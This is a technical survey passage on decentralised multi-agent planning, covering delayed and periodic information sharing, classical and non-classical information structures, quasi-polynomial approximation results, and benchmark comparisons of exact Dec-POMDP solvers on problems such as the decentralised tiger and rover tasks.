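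A constant delay of several steps is harder to handle than periodic exchange. Witsenhausen suggested in 1971 that agents could replace the delayed shared history with a belief about the system state. Varaiya and Walrand proved this for a delay of one step and disproved it for longer delays. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) revisits their counterexample, in which two agents act over three steps with a two-step delay.

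The simpler belief fails because an agent sees the effects of its partner's actions before it receives the information behind them. To interpret those effects, it needs to know which rule its partner was following, and that rule may have depended on older shared data. The coordinator's belief includes the agents' private information and takes earlier rules into account, so the common-information method works for any fixed delay. But with a delay of five steps and two possible observations, a rule must cover 32 private sequences, even ignoring the agent's own past actions, which gives 2³² rules per agent.

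Ooi and colleagues show that periodic sharing every K steps is at least as good for the team as a constant delay of K steps, because the shared information is never more than K steps old. Mrani-Zentar and Yüksel (2024) study one-step delayed and periodic sharing for systems with continuous states in *Decentralized Stochastic Control in Standard Borel Spaces*.

### Who knows what when it matters

Control theorists classify such patterns by comparing what agents know with whom they influence. To do this, they treat the same robot at two different times as two agents, so that each agent acts only once. The standard classes are:

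- Classical: every agent knows everything that the agents before it knew.
- Quasi-classical: if one agent's action can influence what another agent observes, directly or through others, the second agent knows everything the first one knew. In the strictly quasi-classical case, it also knows the first agent's action.
- Non-classical: some agent is influenced by another without knowing what the other knew.

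One-step delayed sharing is quasi-classical because, by the time an agent's action can affect what its partner observes, the partner has received the information the agent used to choose it. With a two-step delay, the action can affect the partner's next observation before that information arrives, so the pattern is usually non-classical.

Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample shows what can go wrong in the non-classical case. Agent 1 sees a number x drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. It may shift the number by any amount u, for a penalty of 0.04u². Agent 2 sees the shifted number plus noise of standard deviation 1 and has to guess the shifted number, for a penalty equal to the squared error.

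Proportional rules are optimal for a single controller with normal noise and quadratic costs, but a different kind of rule does better in this problem. The best proportional rules give an expected cost of 0.96. If agent 1 instead moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5, the total cost falls by more than half. The shifts cost about 0.40 on average, and agent 2 can then tell almost without error which of the two values it is looking at.

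Agent 1's action therefore both changes the system and sends agent 2 a message through it. How agent 2 should read the message depends on how agent 1 encodes it, and vice versa, so the planner can't optimise one rule before the other. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1986 that a discrete version of this problem is NP-complete.

If agent 2 also saw x, the problem would be quasi-classical and trivial. Agent 1 would leave the number unchanged, agent 2 would name it exactly, and the cost would be 0. More generally, quasi-classical problems with linear dynamics, normal noise and quadratic costs always have an optimal strategy that is linear apart from a constant.

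This tractability does not carry over to finite-state problems. The meeting problem is quasi-classical because neither robot influences what the other observes, yet problems of its kind are NP-complete. Even the tiling quiz of 2000 is quasi-classical, since the agents have no effect on the addresses they receive, and it is NEXP-complete. A quasi-classical pattern removes the incentive to signal through the system, but it does not limit how much private information an agent's rule must cover.

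### Near-optimal plans in quasi-polynomial time

*Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) combines the coordinator method with further assumptions to guarantee quasi-polynomial running time. A typical quasi-polynomial bound is n^(log₂ n), which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For n = 1,024, it is 2¹⁰⁰, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for 2ⁿ.

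Besides a suitable sharing pattern, their result for teams requires three conditions:

- **Informative observations.** Any two beliefs b and b′ about the state must lead to clearly different distributions of joint observations. If O is the table of observation probabilities, then ‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ‖b − b′‖₁ for some γ above 0. A sensor that shows the true state with probability γ and a random state otherwise meets this condition.
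- **Strategy-independent beliefs.** Given the common information, the probabilities of the state and the private information must not depend on which policies the agents followed earlier. One-step delayed sharing satisfies this, because the common information contains all earlier actions and observations.
- **Tractable one-step problems.** The coordinator must be able to find the best combination of rules for a single step in polynomial time.

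When observations are informative, old data matters little. Two coordinators that start with different beliefs but see the same shared data soon approximately agree, so the algorithm can plan using only a recent window of that data. An exact version would have to consider every combination of shared and private history, and with four joint observations and four joint actions, there are at least 16⁹ (about 69 billion) combinations by the tenth step.

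For any fixed ε, the algorithm returns a joint policy whose value is within ε of the optimum. General Dec-POMDPs are hard to approximate, but the assumptions exclude the hard cases. If either the information sharing or the informative observations are missing, even finding an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard.

Quasi-polynomial time can also be very long in practice. In the version that learns from experience, the exponent is proportional to γ⁻⁴, so it is 10,000 times larger for a sensor with γ = 0.1 than for one with γ = 1.

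The one-step condition is the most restrictive of the three. Liu and Zhang prove that choosing the rules is NP-hard in general and identify several exceptions. In one, agent 2 sees agent 1's observations immediately, while agent 1 sees agent 2's one step late. Agent 1 then has no private information, so its rule is a single action. The planner can try each action for agent 1 and find agent 2's best reply for every observation.

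The guarantee of near-optimality for ordinary one-step delayed sharing requires independent transitions, independent observations and additive rewards. If the agents' starting states are also independent, such a problem splits into a separate POMDP for each agent, and the agents need not share anything. The guarantee therefore excludes most problems in which delayed sharing would help. The radio stations, for example, do not meet these requirements because the value of sending depends on what the other station does.

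If the one-step problem is intractable, the algorithm can still find an approximate Nash equilibrium, but as with hill climbing, that equilibrium may be far from the best the team could do.

In *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) weakened the requirement on observations for a single agent. They assume only that some procedure can correctly guess the state from one observation with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. Suppose a robot on the four-cell strip can sense only which half it is in. It can't distinguish cells 1 and 2, so γ = 0, but guessing between the two cells in the half it senses gives ρ = 1/2. The largest possible ρ can be computed in polynomial time, while computing the best γ is NP-hard.

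Dobson and colleagues' result applies directly to teams that share everything immediately, since these act as one agent, but the researchers do not extend it to teams with private information. They also report that, if the exponential-time hypothesis is true, no algorithm can do substantially better than quasi-polynomial time.

### Learning what else to share

Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, considered teams that have a fixed sharing pattern and can also pay to share more. Extra sharing can make planning harder by turning a quasi-classical pattern into a non-classical one. To prevent this, they keep the requirements of informative joint observations and tractable one-step problems and add four others:

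- The fixed pattern is quasi-classical before any extra sharing.
- Agents decide what to share using only common information, although what they share may be private.
- Actions that do not affect the state do not appear in anyone's later information.
- If we leave out any one agent, the remaining agents' observations still distinguish every pair of beliefs about the state.

Liu and colleagues prove that planning can be NP-hard or PSPACE-hard when any one of these four requirements is missing and the other three hold. For example, an agent that uses private information to decide whether to share can signal through that decision, which reintroduces the one-step team problem.

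Their algorithm first splits each time step in two, one for sharing and one for acting. It then adds influential actions to the common information when the agents already know the information those actions were based on. Sharing these actions cannot raise the best achievable value, because an agent that knows its partner's information and policy can already work out the action. The resulting problem is strictly quasi-classical, and they prove that this makes beliefs independent of past strategies under their assumptions. The earlier method then finds a joint policy within ε of the optimum in quasi-polynomial time for several standard sharing patterns, some of which need further structural assumptions.

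The fourth requirement excludes many natural decentralised planning problems. In the meeting problem, robot 1's observations contain no information about robot 2's position, so robot 1 can't use them to distinguish two beliefs that differ only in that position. The requirement suits teams whose members all have noisy sensors for the same hidden state, such as two agents listening for a tiger behind one of two doors.

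In experiments on that tiger problem, one-step delayed sharing alone gave an average total reward of 3.31 over ten steps, with rewards scaled between 0 and 1. Letting the agents share more for a small penalty raised this to 3.69 after subtracting the penalties, and sharing everything without a penalty gave 3.87. On a grid problem, the corresponding values were 0.73, 1.03 and 0.15. Sharing everything without a penalty can't lower the optimal value, so the learned policies that scored 0.15 were far from optimal, even though the grid had only nine cells.

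## How large are the problems that exact algorithms solve?

Complexity classes describe how the difficulty of the hardest instances grows with input size, not how long a solver needs for a particular grid or rover mission, so researchers measure solving time on test problems. An exact solver returns a joint policy and a proof that no other joint policy has a higher value. An error-bounded solver returns a policy and an upper bound on the optimal value, which limits how far the policy can be from optimal. A heuristic method returns only a policy, whose value is a lower bound on the optimal value.

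### Bounding the error during the search

For agents with independent transitions and observations, the coverage set algorithm often finds an optimal joint policy early but cannot tell how good it is until the search ends. Petrik and Zilberstein removed this weakness by rewriting the problem as a bilinear program. Let x(s, a) be the probability that agent 1 visits local state s and takes action a there, and let y contain the same probabilities for agent 2. The local states include the time, so each occurs at most once. The planner then has to

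maximise r₁ᵀx + xᵀRy + r₂ᵀy, subject to A₁x = α₁, A₂y = α₂, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

Here r₁ and r₂ contain the local rewards, R contains the joint rewards, and αᵢ is agent i's starting distribution. The equations ensure that an agent leaves each non-terminal local state as often as it enters it. Only the product xᵀRy makes the problem hard. If we fix y, the problem becomes a linear program for agent 1's best response, which is easy to solve.

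As in the coverage set algorithm, the value of agent 1's best response is a convex function. Between two points where we know its value, the function can't rise above the straight line joining those values, which gives an upper bound. The policies found so far give a lower bound. The algorithm next solves agent 1's problem at the point where the two bounds are furthest apart.

In the earlier example, two rovers share one site and lose 4 if both collect data there. Let p be the probability that rover 2 collects. Rover 1's best response is worth 7 at p = 0 and 5 at p = 1, so the upper bound is 7 − 2p. The policies found at these two points are worth 7 − 3.2p and 5, and the larger value at each p is the lower bound. The gap is widest at p = 0.625, where the bounds are 5.75 and 5. If we solve these two MDPs for rover 1 and find rover 2's best response to each policy, the better pair of policies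 is therefore within 0.75 of the optimum. Solving a third MDP at p = 0.625 reduces this margin to 0.2.

The algorithm also skips regions whose upper bound is below the best value found so far. Before the search, a matrix decomposition identifies the combinations of variables that affect the joint reward. In the rover problems, this step reduced the variables to one per shared site without the modeller having to define any events.

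Petrik and Zilberstein tested the method on random problems with two rovers, six sites and 15 units of time. It solved all 200 problems with four shared sites, taking under a second on average. The reported 10,000-fold gain over the coverage set algorithm comes from an indirect comparison, because the two algorithms ran on different computers and different random problems. CPLEX, a commercial optimiser, could not solve a standard integer-programming version of any of Petrik and Zilberstein's problems within 30 minutes.

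The number of shared tasks still limits the method. Guaranteeing half the error with an evenly spaced grid of test points would take twice as many points in each dimension, or 32 times as many in total with five shared sites. The bilinear form also requires two agents, or a larger team that splits into two groups with no joint rewards inside either group.

### Planning over distributions of states

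In a meeting problem, almost every step can bring a joint reward, so there are few variables to remove. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* introduced Markov policy search, an algorithm for such cases. It treats the probability distribution over system states as the state of a new planning problem. An action in this problem is a decision rule, which gives every agent an action for each of its local states. The new problem is deterministic because the current distribution and the rule determine the next distribution.

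The search keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each distribution it visits. The initial upper bounds come from the ordinary MDP in which every agent sees the whole state, and the initial lower bounds can come from any joint policy. In each trial, the algorithm follows the rules with the highest upper bounds to the end of the horizon and updates the bounds for the distributions along the way. It stops when the two bounds for the starting distribution are close enough.

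On the four-cell strip, a single trial is enough. The controller that sees both robots succeeds with probability 0.7168, which is the first upper bound. The most promising rule is for both robots to move inwards, which leads to the distribution with probabilities 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The best decision rule for the last step then gives 0.6144, so the upper bound for moving inwards falls to that value. No other first move has an upper bound above 0.512, so 0.6144 is optimal.

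Larger problems have too many decision rules to list. On a 3 × 3 grid with five actions, two robots have 5¹⁸ (about 3.8 trillion) joint rules for a single step. The algorithm therefore uses constraint optimisation, which finds the best rule without trying them all.

Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2013), in *Producing Efficient Error-bounded Solutions for Transition Independent Decentralized MDPs*, made the search faster by proving that the optimal value is a convex function of the distribution. Bounds for the distributions it has visited therefore also give bounds for those it has not. With two agents and a permitted error of 0.1, they report these times:

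| Problem | System states | Steps | Value | 2012 algorithm | 2013 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recycling robots | 4 | 100 | 308.78 | 0.4 s | about 0 s |
| meeting on a 3 × 3 grid | 81 | 100 | 94.26 to 94.35 | 2,213 s | 208 s |
| meeting on an 8 × 8 grid | 4,096 | 100 | 93.68 | 215 s | 25 s |
| navigation, MIT map | 7,225 | 100 | 154.93 | 1,236 s | 242 s |
| navigation, ISR map | 8,100 | 100 | 182.54 | 1,294 s | 336 s |
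| navigation, Pentagon map | 9,801 | 50 | 76.39 | 1,034 s | 199 s |

The 2012 and 2013 papers disagree on two entries. The 2013 paper lists the Pentagon result under 100 steps, but the 2012 paper gives the same value and time for 50. For the 3 × 3 grid, the 2012 paper reports 13 seconds instead of 2,213, so the tenfold speed-up may not be real. On the other three large problems, the newer algorithm is four to eight times faster.

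For comparison, a leading exact solver for general Dec-POMDPs could solve the 8 × 8 grid for at most five steps. It searches over policies that depend on whole histories, and independent agents do not need such policies.

Markov policy search can also solve problems with larger teams. It solved random variants of the recycling problem with six agents and ten steps in about 5,000 seconds, and with ten agents in about 40,000 seconds on a more powerful machine. In 2013, Dibangoye and colleagues solved a problem with 14 agents to within an error of 0.1, using a discount factor of 0.9. Each agent has only two local states and three actions, but the team has 16,384 system states and nearly 4.8 million joint actions.

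### Three ways to solve general problems

When agents affect each other's states or observations, exact solvers have to deal with histories. Their usual test is the decentralised tiger problem. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides riches. At every step, each of two agents either listens or opens a door. If both listen, both hear the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.7225, according to *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026), so each is right with probability 0.85. After an agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door and the game continues.

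The team loses 2 when both agents listen. It earns 20 when both open the door without the tiger, loses 50 when both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 when they open different doors. If one agent opens a door while the other listens, the team earns 9 if the tiger is not behind that door and loses 101 if it is.

In 2004 Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein introduced an exact dynamic programming algorithm for these problems. It builds policy trees from the last step backwards and prunes them as it goes. A new tree consists of a first action and one existing tree for each observation, so in the tiger problem, with three actions and two observations, N trees produce 3N² longer ones. Without pruning, three one-step trees would become 27 two-step trees, 2,187 three-step trees and more than 14 million four-step trees. Memory runs out first, partly because the algorithm can't use a known starting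 state to rule out trees.

Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein (2005, reposted 2012), in *MAA*, search forwards instead. Their algorithm, multi-agent A-star, extends partial joint policies one step at a time, always choosing the policy with the highest score. The score is the exact value of the steps already planned plus an optimistic estimate for the rest, obtained for example by assuming that the agents will see the state from then on. The algorithm stops when a complete policy is worth at least as much as every remaining score.

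This was apparently the first general exact algorithm to solve the tiger problem for four steps. With the estimate just described, it evaluated 944,512,102 of about 2 × 10¹⁴ pairs of policies. Four-step problems took up to several hours. A fifth step is far harder because each agent then has 16 possible histories and three actions to choose from for each, so a single four-step joint policy can be extended in 3³², or about 2 × 10¹⁵, ways.

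A third approach extends the search over state distributions to agents with histories. Its planning state, called an occupancy state, is a probability distribution over system states and all the agents' histories. The problem is again deterministic with a convex value function, so the same kind of search with upper and lower bounds works. However, Dibangoye, Buffet and Simonin note that the occupancy states and decision rules can grow exponentially with time. In the tiger problem, for example, there are 2 × 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ (about two million) combinations of tiger position and histories after each agent has made ten observations. The main bottleneck is choosing the best decision rule.

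FB-HSVI, the general solver from 2013, reduces this number by merging histories that have the same consequences. In the tiger problem, as long as both agents only listen, an agent needs to know how often it heard the tiger on each side but not in which order.

*Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) presents a planner that chooses decision rules one agent at a time, although the agents still act simultaneously when they carry out the plan. Each update takes time polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and the current set of value functions, whereas an update that chooses all the agents' rules at once can take doubly exponential time. The occupancy state can still grow exponentially with the horizon.

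### Recent results and what they prove

For the tiger problem without communication, the exact search that Al-Husseini and colleagues published in 2026 reached a horizon of ten steps in under five minutes. Peralez and colleagues report values for horizons of up to 100 steps, computed on one processor core in at most an hour. Their method eventually converges to a near-optimal policy, but they give no upper bounds for the policies it found within the hour. The table compares these policies with FB-HSVI's and adds upper bounds, where available, from other results or directly from the rewards. A dash means no figure is available from these sources.

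| Problem | States | Steps | FB-HSVI | Peralez and colleagues | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | 2 | 10 | 15.18 | 15.18 | 15.18 |
| tiger | 2 | 20 | 28.75 | 30.37 | 400 |
| tiger | 2 | 100 | 170.90 | 170.91 | 2,000 |
| shared radio channel | 4 | 100 | 90.76 | 90.76 | 100 |
| recycling robots | 4 | 100 | 308.78 | 308.79 | 308.78 |
| meeting on a 2 × 2 grid | 16 | 100 | 75.92 | 78.37 | – |
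| meeting on a 3 × 3 grid | 81 | 100 | 94.24 | 94.35 | 94.35 |
| pushing boxes | 100 | 100 | – | 2,366.21 | – |
| Mars rovers | 256 | 100 | 249.92 | 255.18 | – |

The recycling robots and the 3 × 3 grid belong to the independent class, so their upper bounds come from the error-bounded search of 2013. On the grid, the newer policy's value equals the upper bound, so the optimum is known to two decimal places. For the recycling robots, the two values differ only by rounding. The bounds of 400 and 2,000 for the tiger problem assume that the team earns 20 at every step, as it could if it always knew where the tiger was.

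Such loose bounds are one reason long horizons are hard to solve exactly. In *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) compute upper bounds for long horizons by assuming that the agents learn the state every few steps. This extra information can't lower the best achievable value, so the bound is still valid, and revealing the state regularly limits how many beliefs the algorithm has to consider.

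The tiger results for long horizons are less impressive than they look, because short plans run one after another achieve the same values. In an optimal three-step plan, each agent listens twice, then opens the opposite door if it heard the tiger on the same side both times and listens again otherwise. This plan is worth 5.19. The tiger is then equally likely to be behind either door, so the agents can forget what they heard and start again. The best four-step plan is worth 4.80. Two three-step plans and one four-step plan give 15.18 over ten steps, and 32 three-step plans and one four-step plan give 170.91 over 100 steps, exactly the values in the table.

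The same method improves on the published values for 20 steps. A five-step plan in which both agents listen four times, then open a door only if at least three of the four sounds agree, is worth 7.03. Five three-step plans followed by this one give 5 × 5.19 + 7.03 = 32.98. FB-HSVI reached 28.75, Peralez and colleagues reached 30.37, and a heuristic method in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) reached 31.58. None of these three values is therefore optimal, even though the problem has only two states.

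Peralez and colleagues also tested larger teams, where the planner that chooses all rules at once often ran out of time. Their planner found policies for seven recycling robots over ten steps. In the five-agent tiger problem, its policy had a value of 3.84 over four steps but −5.43 over eight. Repeating the four-step policy would give at least 7.68 over eight steps if the two doors are interchangeable, as they are in the two-agent version. The method can therefore produce policies for teams that exact solvers cannot handle, but those policies may be far from optimal.

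### Why the tests are easier than the worst case

Many test problems need little memory. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration* found that reactive policies, which keep no summary of the past, do well on the box-pushing and Mars rover problems. In this respect, both are easier than the tiger problem, although they have many more states. On the tiger problem, the method's value over 100 steps rose from −123.01 with one memory state to 152.04 with four. The paper therefore calls for tests in which agents need memory, as well as tests with more states.

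A long horizon may also add very little difficulty. On the 8 × 8 grid, the optimal value is 3.68 for ten steps, 13.68 for 20 and 93.68 for 100. After the first ten steps, each further step adds 1 to the value, because the robots have met and only need to stay together. On the MIT map, Markov policy search took 181 seconds to solve 30 steps but 321 seconds to solve 20.

Even on a huge board, the tiling quiz can be shorter than the longest tiger tests. But an agent can't forget its address halfway through, and few of its histories have the same consequences, so a solver that relies on short memory or merging histories gains little.

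A problem can still be hard when the system's behaviour has no randomness. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) notes that uncertainty about the initial state can still produce exponentially many joint histories. Its method for large deterministic problems looks for a Nash equilibrium, which may be suboptimal.

Good results on these tests do not establish how hard the problems are on average. That would require a probability distribution over problems of every size and a proof of how the average running time grows with size. The standard tests are a handful of problems that researchers designed individually, most with a fixed number of states. Random tests come closer, but they sample narrow families of problems. The rover experiments, for instance, fix the number of sites and the length of the day.

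In the random recycling problems, adding more joint rewards hardly changed the running time of Markov policy search. Each robot had two local states and the horizon was ten, so the result need not hold for robots with 20 local states or for agents whose observations depend on each other. Conversely, the NP- and NEXP-completeness theorems don't rule out that most problems people want to solve are easy.
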